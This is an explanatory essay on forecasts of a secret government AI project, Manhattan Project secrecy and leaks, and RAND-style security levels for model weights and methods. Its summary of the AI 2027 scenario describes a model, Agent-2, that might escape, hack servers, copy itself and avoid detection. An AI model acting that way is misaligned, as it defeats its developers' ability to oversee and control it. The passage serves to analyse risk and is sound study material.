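# Secret government projects in AI scenarios and the openness of commercial AI labs

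## What a secret project has to hide, and how the Manhattan Project did it

A secret national AI project would be directed by a state and would hide its work, staff and results from outsiders. Some widely read scenarios of advanced AI include such a project, usually modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Others place the secret work in a sealed unit inside a company. Today, the companies that train the most capable AI models, or models close to them, are much more open. These companies, known as frontier labs, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few others. They sell access to their models, publish some of their research, seek investors, appear in the press most weeks and lose employees to one another. Within months of a release, competitors put out similarly capable models that anyone may download.

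The Manhattan Project has become a common comparison in American policy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites several examples, including Energy Secretary Chris Wright calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison involves assumptions about secrecy, some of which can be tested against the wartime record.

### Five things to hide

A project can hide its existence. It can also hide its capabilities, since a well-known lab may have a model that nobody outside has tried. It can hide how it makes its product and guard the product itself, which for the Manhattan Project meant a few bombs and the material in them, and for an AI developer means a computer file. It can also hide its plans, such as what it will build next and how its owners intend to use the result.

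A project can lose some of these secrets and keep others. The bombing of Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 revealed the American project's existence and capability, but the designs stayed classified and the remaining plutonium stayed under guard. A commercial lab cannot hide that it exists, and it can conceal what a model does only until it wants to sell the model, but it may guard its methods and its product quite closely. A prediction that AI will "go secret" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of the five will be hidden.

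The damage also depends on which secret leaks. A rival who learns that a project exists gains a reason to start one, and a rival who learns that it works can stop worrying that the research is a dead end. A rival who steals the methods saves years of research but still has to build the factories.

### Weights, algorithmic secrets and security levels

A trained AI model is unusually easy to copy. It consists of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model performs well. Training may take a very large computing cluster, but anyone who copies the file of weights and has the hardware to run it has the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast a government AI project in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, compares such a theft to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is fair to the extent that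 the thief gets a complete copy, but the plutonium in a real bomb could not be copied like a file.

The methods behind a model are a separate asset. Aschenbrenner calls them algorithmic secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, calls them "algorithmic insights" and defines one as any new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. Some apply during training (a better architecture, a better way to clean data), some apply afterwards (ways to tune a finished model with human feedback), and some make a model cheaper or stronger when it runs. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year.

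Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who steals a model's weights can use that one model immediately, while a thief who steals an insight has nothing to run but can apply it to every later model, provided they also have the chips, data and engineers. The most valuable insights aren't necessarily the hardest to steal. For example, the attention mechanism central to the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, is compact enough that someone could have revealed it in an overheard phone call.

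Size therefore helps a defender protect model weights but hardly helps protect ideas. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a task force of engineers and security specialists, proposes a physical limit on how much data can leave the enclosure where the weights are stored, so that an intruder who beats every other defense still cannot get the file out. Such a limit would not stop someone from explaining an idea in conversation.

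RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, provide a common scale for how well model weights and algorithmic secrets are protected. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues devised the levels for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended them to algorithmic secrets. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

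| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Intrusion detection, monitoring of key computers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing within teams on a need-to-know basis, exit procedures for leavers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal compartments with codewords, screening of new hires, no personal devices |
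| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state services | Production networks cut off from outside, shielded rooms, strict travel rules |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Isolated facilities and government-standard vetting, perhaps with state help |

A lab can protect different assets at different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its methods. SL5, the top level, is much stricter than SL4. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. To defend against such an attacker, they call for a network with no outside connection and buildings that follow the American rules for a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a secured room or building for highly classified material). People with unescorted access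 to the protected zones would work under a two-person rule. The task force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. It leaves open whether a private company can vet its people well enough without the state.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting methods is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their task requires. The Manhattan Project followed the same principle. Physicists had begun trying to keep fission research secret before the project started, but their first attempt failed.

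### From a voluntary halt to a closed project

In early 1939, weeks after the news that uranium nuclei split when neutrons strike them, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in the democracies to stop publishing on the subject. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the attempt from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, said "Nuts!" when first approached, but later agreed to delay a paper when a majority wanted it. Niels Bohr agreed to help, though he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The plan failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris, which had received one speculative letter from Szilard and then heard nothing for weeks, published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

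The French later refused a pact for both principled and practical reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His group also feared that others would publish first and take the credit, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement which, so far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. They also didn't believe that papers circulating privately among four countries would stay out of Germany. Most of these objections concern competition and would apply to any group of rivals asked to keep quiet together.

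By the end of March 1939, any government could read in the journals that fission releases two or three neutrons and that the rare isotope uranium-235 is the one that fissions. That was enough to make a chain reaction plausible. The voluntary halt came a year later, after the physicist Gregory Breit proposed a committee in April 1940 to control publication in American scientific journals. The army's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, explains the procedure. An editor who doubted whether a uranium paper should appear sent it to Breit, who circulated it to a small subcommittee and told the editor the outcome. No law required editors to take part. Smyth judged the arrangement very successful, but added that the flow of papers soon stopped anyway because most physicists had gone into war work.

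The timing of the secrecy mattered because the discoveries that went unpublished in the spring of 1940 were much closer to a weapon than anything in print. Weart's list of them includes the suitability of carbon for a reactor, the possibility of making plutonium in one, and the calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls in Britain that a bomb needed an attainable amount of uranium-235. But withholding a discovery did not stop others from making it. Weart credits groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union with separately reaching the idea of a self-sustaining reactor, which also went unpublished.

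The government then took over from the volunteers. By late 1941 President Roosevelt had confined discussion of general policy to six people: himself, the vice president, the secretary of war, the army chief of staff, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. In September 1942 General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers took command and imposed compartmentalization throughout the project. Operators at Oak Ridge in Tennessee kept dial readings within a range without knowing that their machines were separating uranium isotopes. Groves divided the main work among three sites in sparsely populated areas: Oak Ridge for uranium, Hanford in Washington State for plutonium, and Los Alamos in New Mexico for the weapon. Army censors read the mail at Los Alamos. From 1943 the federal Office of Censorship asked newspapers and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, and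 nearly all complied. The money, about $2 billion by the end, passed through army appropriations under uninformative headings, and only a few congressional leaders learned its purpose.

At its peak in 1944 the project employed about 130,000 people. *Life* magazine estimated in August 1945 that a few dozen had known its full meaning and that perhaps a thousand more had known it involved atoms. That was a guess, and it looks low for Los Alamos, where the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, held a regular colloquium for the scientific staff because he thought they could not solve the problem without sharing their work. Even so, the estimate suggests that only a small share of the workers knew what the project was for. Harry Truman was not fully briefed until after he became president.

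Much of this was possible because the state was the only customer, so nobody needed to advertise, satisfy investors or explain an order to a supplier. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) describes how the physicist Norman Hilberry went to the National Carbon company in 1942 for 250 tons of very pure graphite and offered the highest war-production priority. The next morning, a company liaison told him that the instructions from Washington were to "do what you tell me to do and shut up". The War Production Board took over the firm's capacity within the week.

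Even so, purchases gave hints. When Szilard first looked for graphite by the ton, apparently no single American customer had ever ordered so much, and people at National Carbon tried to guess what the order was for. Szilard did not know that his contact there, Herbert MacPherson, had a doctorate in physics and kept up with nuclear research.

### What got out

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred the project's existence from what was missing in Western journals. In 1940, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium sometimes fissions without any neutron from outside. In early 1942 he looked through the journals for responses and found none. He also noticed that the leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov,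 later called the lack of any American response one of the things that convinced the Soviets. That remark comes third-hand, from a book by Herbert York quoted on the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books. Flyorov's letter was also not the only warning, since Soviet intelligence had begun receiving British documents on the bomb in 1941.

Withholding papers left a gap that was visible even to the general public. A wartime item in TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, that scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship", and that *The Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little open research remained.

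People inside the project leaked its methods. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, and Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate who arrived as a teenager, each passed information about the plutonium bomb to Soviet agents. Neither knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check the two accounts against each other. Compartmentalization did little to stop them because both worked inside the compartment that held the design. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test.

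Secrecy held much better against Germany. The historian Mark Walker notes in an overview for the Deutsches Museum that Heisenberg told German leaders during the war that the Americans were probably working on fission. The existence of a project would therefore not have surprised him, but he had no idea how far it had got. After his capture in 1945, his American interrogator let him believe that the United States had not worked on uranium at all, and the interned German physicists thought their own research would be valuable to the Allies until they heard the radio reports of Hiroshima.

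Six days after the bombing, the American government itself published the Smyth Report, which set out the physics of fission, the organization of the project, and the routes to uranium-235 and plutonium in general terms. Its account of the early years even lists committee members and the sums in individual contracts. It left out the engineering details and did not describe implosion, the technique that set off the plutonium bomb. One purpose of the report was to show scientists what they could discuss in public. Smyth also hoped that scientists whose wartime papers had been withheld would get professional credit for them. According to APS News (2024), John Tate, the editor of *The Physical Review*, sent a batch of these papers forward for publication in March 1946 and warned that their appearance might bring criticism.

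### Did a withheld measurement stop the German bomb?

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses one episode from this history to show how much a single secret can matter. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Graphite and heavy water were the main candidates. Aschenbrenner writes that Fermi found graphite suitable and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured graphite incorrectly and judged it useless. With no American figure to check against, the Germans chose heavy water, which by Aschenbrenner's account doomed their project.

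Historians who have gone through the German reports reject the causal claim, but other parts of this account are right. Fermi had an encouraging result and kept it back after Szilard pressed him, and Bothe reported against graphite. Sources differ on when Fermi made the measurement. Aschenbrenner dates it to the fall of 1940, while Park and colleagues put it in April 1940 and Smyth has the results reaching the White House by May.

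Walker calls the story of Bothe's mistake a myth. In *Nazis and the Bomb*, he says the Germans chose heavy water because the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway seemed able to meet their initial needs at fairly low cost. He also thinks the choice of moderator did not decide the outcome. In the winter of 1941–42, German Army Ordnance asked when it could expect nuclear weapons. The scientists answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take enormous resources and could not come soon. The army kept the research at laboratory scale. Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942, when the United States began investing in industrial plants and Germany did not.

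Park and colleagues re-examined the measurements. Physicists express the chance that an atom captures a neutron as an area, here in millibarns, and a lower figure means a better moderator. Werner Heisenberg had predicted about 3 for pure carbon. Bothe measured 9.2 for the best German industrial graphite, subtracted 1.7 for impurities found in its ash, and arrived at 7.5 for carbon itself, close to the maximum of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated for a working reactor. But he underestimated the graphite's boron, which captures neutrons very strongly, because some of it escapes when graphite burns. He also used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

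Fermi used the same wrong value. In January 1941, two weeks before Bothe's experiment, he too burned a graphite sample and found less than half the boron absorption he expected. Park and colleagues think his encouraging April 1940 figure of 3.0 was so low almost certainly because of his own errors. With modern data, the German graphite comes out at 7.7 and the grade the Americans eventually used at 4.1, so the German material really was bad.

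The Americans' advantage was their raw material. A Pennsylvania oil company happened to produce an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, and graphite made from it, after further purification, went into the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942. Germany had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, three months before Fermi had anything to publish. Germany then ran so short of every kind of coke that steelmaking suffered. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that his firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but the American reactor took hundreds of tons.

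If Fermi had published anyway, Bothe would have had a second reason, besides Heisenberg's prediction, to suspect his sample. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, identified the boron within months without Fermi's help. The army's review of February 1942 acknowledged the contamination but still rejected graphite, on the grounds that anything purer was practically impossible to produce. Publication might have started a search for cleaner material earlier, but it probably would not have supplied any.

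Plutonium is a better example for Aschenbrenner's purpose, because open publication did help the German project there. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker worked out that a reactor would produce a new explosive element, now called plutonium, and Walker notes that he drew on papers from Britain, Denmark, France and the United States. In the graphite affair, it may have been Germany's own secrecy that mattered. Army Ordnance distributed its scientists' reports on a need-to-know basis, and Bothe, as far as Park and colleagues can tell, never directly learned what Hanle had found.

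## The case that a secret government project is coming

Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness in June 2024, shortly after OpenAI dismissed him. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and "superintelligence" to mean AI much smarter than any human. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems that can do AI research would speed up their own improvement. He calls this an intelligence explosion.

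He then argues that military power will depend on superintelligence. Private labs cannot protect it from a determined state's spies, he says, and only a government can vet, monitor and punish people strictly enough to do so. He concludes that the government will take charge of building it.

### Superintelligence as a weapon

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be decisive. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. An American-led coalition of roughly equal size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology. He thinks billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade,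 so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be just as decisive. Such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used.

The comparison leaves out manufacturing. The coalition had already built its aircraft and guided weapons by 1991, while a country one year ahead in superintelligence might have little more than designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would staff the factories, and that some attacks, such as hacking an opposing military, need little manufacturing. He admits that nobody knows how much friction would slow this down. But the later steps of his argument don't require certainty, because a serious chance that a rival could gain such an advantage would be enough to get a government's attention.

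He also thinks China could be that rival. By 2024 it could make chips good enough for large AI models, and over the previous decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected it to steal any methods it lacked.

### Why a lab could not keep the secret

The security chapter of Situational Awareness gives examples of how easy it would be to steal the labs' secrets. A Google engineer copied company code into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Google did not notice at the time, though Aschenbrenner thinks it probably has the best security of any lab. He writes that thousands of people across the labs know the most important secrets, that there are almost no background checks, and that some of these people talk about the secrets at parties.

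He thinks private companies can keep secrets. Quantitative trading firms protect strategies that an employee could explain in an hour, and he thinks labs could do as well against ordinary industrial espionage. His claim is about a state that makes stealing AGI its first priority and spends billions of dollars on it. His main evidence for this claim is the estimate of one unnamed security expert, who thought that China would probably get the model weights despite an all-out private security effort, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance below 10 percent.

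A government can impose intense vetting, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers like military bases and draw on the National Security Agency's expertise. Federal authorities already do some of this for private companies, as when they arrested the Google engineer. A national project would add much closer control over people who have not leaked anything. Aschenbrenner lists security clearances, regular integrity tests, constant monitoring, rigid information silos and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". All research staff would work in a SCIF, a secure facility for handling classified information.

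He expects labs to resist these measures because each would fear falling behind the others. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown may lose customers to one that doesn't. He argues that the country would benefit far more from progress at 90 percent speed that stays secret than from progress at full speed that China copies immediately.

### What he thinks the methods are worth

Aschenbrenner thinks it is more urgent to protect algorithmic secrets than weights, because labs were already developing the methods for AGI in 2024, while the weights of an AGI did not yet exist. Like the RAND study, he puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth about ten times the computing power and a four-year lead about a hundred times.

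He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, and he wrote that if they could defend their secrets, the advantage "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By comparison, he thought American export controls on AI chips raised Chinese labs' computing costs by perhaps a factor of three.

The estimate depends on rivals neither stealing the methods nor discovering them independently. Aschenbrenner thought independent discovery would become harder because leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. He therefore expected the gap between their models and openly available ones to grow, a prediction that can be tested against the open-weight models released since 2024. He was also fairly optimistic that labs could keep their methods secret, because he guessed that only dozens of people at any one lab need to know the key implementation details of a particular breakthrough.

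### From "the government must" to "the government will"

In *The Project*, the chapter of Situational Awareness that describes the takeover, Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the government will step in, whether or not that turns out well. But he spends most of the chapter arguing that it should. He says that no chief executive should have sole command of something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that courts, laws and military norms have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also thinks competing companies would struggle to slow down together if a model looked dangerous.

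Aschenbrenner's chapter advocates the project as well as predicting it, and he calls it the only sane option. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach also reads the chapter as advocacy, but describing it as a call for the largest peacetime nationalization of industry in American history overstates how much ownership Aschenbrenner wants the state to take.

Good reasons for a government to act don't show that it will, unless officials come to accept those reasons and can agree on a response. Aschenbrenner argues from history that they will. In late February 2020 few American officials took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, Fermi waited months for $6,000, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb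 for months before the full effort began that December.

Both examples support his view that the government can be very late and then move very fast. They are weaker evidence that it will take control of AI development. During Covid the government mostly spent money and restricted movement. The bomb project began with academic research that had no customers or shareholders, while a government that took over frontier AI would have to deal with some of the most valuable companies in the world.

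### What "The Project" would look like

Aschenbrenner says the government might literally nationalize the labs and have the military employ their researchers, but he expects something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It could be a joint venture between the government, the labs and the large cloud companies. The leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the voluntary safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. He notes that this arrangement would leave far more in private hands than the nuclear weapons program does, since no company may possess a finished warhead.

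The core research team, a few hundred people, would move to a secure location. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Allies would join under something like the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact by which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner wants to include Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, as well as Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain. Allies would add resources, but more people would know the secrets, and some might leak them. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, joined the Manhattan Project as part of the British mission.

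This project would be less secret than the Manhattan Project. Aschenbrenner says the country probably shouldn't keep such a project secret from Congress again, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials. With public appropriations on that scale, everyone would know the project existed. The government would hide the methods and the weights, and presumably its plans and what the newest models could do.

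He doesn't expect the secrecy to cover every use of AI or to last indefinitely. He expects companies to develop civilian uses of superintelligence once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Models a couple of years behind the best might be open to everyone.

### Dates and triggers

Aschenbrenner attached dates to most of this, which makes the forecast easier to check than most.

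| Period | What he expected |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving |
| By mid-2026 | American labs leak key AGI methods to China, unless they greatly improve security |
| Around 2026/27 | The mood in Washington turns somber, and officials ask whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project gets under way and the core team moves to a secure site |
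| 2027/28 | AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

He also thinks minds in Washington might change after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems by itself. Another possible trigger is the discovery that Chinese intelligence has infiltrated the leading labs, which he considers fairly likely to be a major factor. A large Chinese AGI program would add to the pressure. He expects the underlying pressure to come from a growing consensus among scientists, executives and officials that AGI is close.

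Some of his predictions are worded so loosely that they would be hard to prove wrong. He expects "some form of government AGI project", and says elsewhere that the national security state will get very heavily involved "in one form or another". A few large defense contracts might satisfy that. His predictions that the labs will merge and that their researchers will move to a secure site are much more specific, and only those changes would produce the kind of secrecy he describes.

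### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, a congressional advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

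Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and the money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which moves an order ahead of a supplier's other work. The Commission borrowed the funding and the purchasing priority from the Manhattan Project, where the same kind of priority got Hilberry his graphite. The recommendation includes nothing about secrecy, compartmentalization, censorship, merging the labs or moving their staff.

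The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, used the same comparison in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The memorandum recommended several "moonshot" programs, with the Manhattan Project as one model. Both documents show that the analogy had reached people who advise the government, but neither is good evidence that officials were planning a secret project.

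### A more detailed plan

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, comes much closer to Aschenbrenner's version. The Harrises spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and lab researchers. They conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work.

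The joke shows what some staff believed. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite include the thefts at Google, phishing attempts against OpenAI employees and the theft of a Microsoft encryption key. These show that China is trying to get in and sometimes succeeds, but not that it has access to every lab. The claim that it does depends on anonymous interviews in a partly redacted document, so outsiders can't check it.

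Harris and Harris also cite the risk of sabotage. Former special forces operators who toured a large AI data center described an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 that could disable a $2 billion site for at least six months. A lab that lost its secure data center during a race would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where a spy could steal the weights. Several teams were studying whether existing data centers could be made secure enough, and their preliminary answer was no, in which case the project would need new sites far from cities.

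Yet Harris and Harris don't want the government to run the project day to day. Most of the specialists they asked about this, including people in government, thought the government would do it badly because frontier AI advances too fast. Harris and Harris favor a public-private partnership, probably under the Department of Energy, in which officials supervise at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

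Cost is another reason to keep companies involved. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris doubt that the government could pay for everything, so they suggest letting investors earn returns from models the project can safely sell. Even this security-minded project would therefore have customers and could not hide everything its models do.

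They also warn that Congress might fund the whole project after a sufficiently alarming demonstration, but that by then it would probably be too late to secure it, because new data centers and trusted supply chains take years to build. Aschenbrenner thinks that a government that steps in only at the very end will find the secrets and weights already stolen.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a stronger form of government control, in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct authority. It sets out four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks.

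### Public control for other reasons

By 2026 AI executives were openly discussing nationalization, but often for reasons that had little to do with spies. Around the start of March, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". According to Futurism, he added that this didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. Cassel reports in *Sam Altman wonders* that Altman also called close partnership between governments and AI companies "super important".

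Altman was speaking during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the terms of military contracts. Officials had suggested forcing Anthropic to agree by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts. Cassel cites a *Fortune* editor who called this a kind of "soft nationalization", meaning government control without ownership. Such pressure can change who may use a model and for what purposes, without making the model or the research more secret.

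Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, gave a different reason when he warned other executives about a political backlash. At a technology summit covered in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* in March 2026, he said that an industry that takes white-collar jobs and also refuses to help the military should expect nationalization. In June, *Fortune* (2026) quoted him as saying that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. *Fortune* linked the backlash to more than 142,000 technology layoffs in the first months of 2026, some of which companies had attributed to AI investment.

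Others favor public ownership on economic or democratic grounds. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) emphasizes job losses and the risk that an AI investment bubble will burst. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for models that serve democratic values instead of corporate profits. A government that takes over a lab to make it publicly accountable has a reason to publish more than the company did, so support for nationalization is not by itself support for Aschenbrenner's forecast.

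### Could the forecast bring about the project?

A prediction of this kind can help cause what it predicts. If American officials read that superintelligence will decide the next war and that China will soon race for it, they have a reason to start racing first. Chinese officials can read the same essay and draw the same conclusion. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of recent papers, describes a sharp debate over whether great-power competition in AI is unavoidable or a self-fulfilling prophecy. The dominant position in those papers is to take the competition as given and look for ways to manage it.

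The small German bomb effort showed that a feared rival may not be racing. The objection is particularly strong where Aschenbrenner dismisses alternatives. He calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking it. Officials who believe him have less reason to try for one, and if they didn't try, his prediction would look correct.

Harris and Harris say the essay brought the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. The Commission's recommendation followed within months. This fits the objection, but the timing alone doesn't show that the essay caused the recommendation.

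Aschenbrenner can reply that the technology will drive the government's decision, and that his essay only anticipates it. If a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, he writes, "of course the Feds would step in". There is some evidence that others already thought this way. Harris and Harris report that a lab researcher urged them to recommend nationalization well before the essay appeared. SCSP published its own strategy for technological competition in May 2024, a month before Situational Awareness. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the two and concluded that the essay was probably influential but that mainstream security policy was already moving in a similar direction.

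This reply is more convincing about government involvement in general than about the particular project Aschenbrenner describes. Officials worried about AI and China could choose export controls, contracts or safety rules without merging the labs and moving their researchers into secure facilities. His essay could still influence their choice, and he seems to want it to, since he writes that if the project is inevitable, "earlier seems better".

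## How AI 2027 puts secrecy inside a private company

Aschenbrenner expects the state to impose secrecy on the labs, but in *AI 2027* a company adopts it on its own, and the US government never takes full ownership of that company. The scenario was published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story that runs month by month through much of 2027 and then splits into two endings. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, its Chinese rival DeepCent, and a series of OpenBrain models numbered Agent-0 to Agent-5. The other American labs are three to nine months behind OpenBrain.

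### A company stops releasing its best model

Until the end of 2026, OpenBrain behaves much like a frontier lab today. It releases Agent-1 because competitors have caught up with its previous model, one of them with an open-weight model, and later it sells a cheaper version. The Defense Department gives it more work under a contract that OpenBrain announces quietly. In early 2026 its security is at SL2, enough to stop a moderate effort by professional hackers. About 5 percent of the staff work on security, but they mostly can't get approval for measures that would slow research. Aschenbrenner makes the same complaint about real labs in *Lock Down the Labs*, saying they measure their security against "random tech startups".

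The secrecy begins in January 2027 with Agent-2, which triples the speed at which OpenBrain finds better algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain decides not to release it, officially because of this danger, though AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision. OpenBrain also wants to use the model for its own research, which is known as internal deployment. Further training is still improving the model, and labs usually wait a few months before a release. So the secrecy is at first an ordinary delay that the company has good reasons to extend, and it requires no new law or government order.

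AI safety researchers had warned for years that if AI automated AI research, humans might no longer be able to follow what was happening. OpenBrain uses the same warning as a reason to keep the public uninformed. From then on, the public has an increasingly outdated idea of what the best models can do.

Agent-2's full capabilities are known only to a silo, the small group inside a larger organization that knows about a model or result. According to the AI Futures Project, this silo consists of 200 people from OpenBrain and 50 government officials. Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 on alignment (getting the models to pursue the goals their developers intend). The officials come from the White House, the Defense and Energy Departments, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the US AI Safety Institute, and none are from Congress.

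The silo also contains several Chinese spies, many of them coerced, for example through family members in China. Beijing therefore learns about Agent-2 before Congress does. OpenBrain's secrecy keeps customers and voters from knowing what the model can do, but largely fails against China, the rival that the later security measures are meant to stop.

### The government comes in by contract

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. It does so out of self-interest. The executive branch might find out anyway, and it is the only body that could still stop the company, since Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little to matter. The executive branch can also help OpenBrain by cutting red tape, assisting with security, overriding state laws and perhaps holding back competitors.

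Officials are most interested in Agent-2's hacking ability. It is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can work at once. Somebody suggests nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer writes a memo with options from doing nothing to a full takeover. The President's advisers, who come from the technology industry, tell him that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract instead.

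China then steals Agent-2's weights. Aschenbrenner expects this kind of shock to lead to a government takeover, but in AI 2027 the White House leaves OpenBrain in private hands. It puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent.

By May OpenBrain has a much better model, Agent-3, which it doesn't plan to release either. Officials are fairly satisfied with the protection of the weights, since a repeat of the February theft would now take more than three months. Algorithmic secrets are still a problem, because OpenBrain's employees work in an ordinary San Francisco office, go to parties and share homes with people from other AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of the same weakness in real labs. The story shows why it is useful to rate the security of weights and of algorithmic secrets separately, as Dean (2025)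 does in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario.

The contract now requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, who it fears might talk to the press. One spy, who isn't a Chinese citizen, remains at the company and keeps reporting to Beijing.

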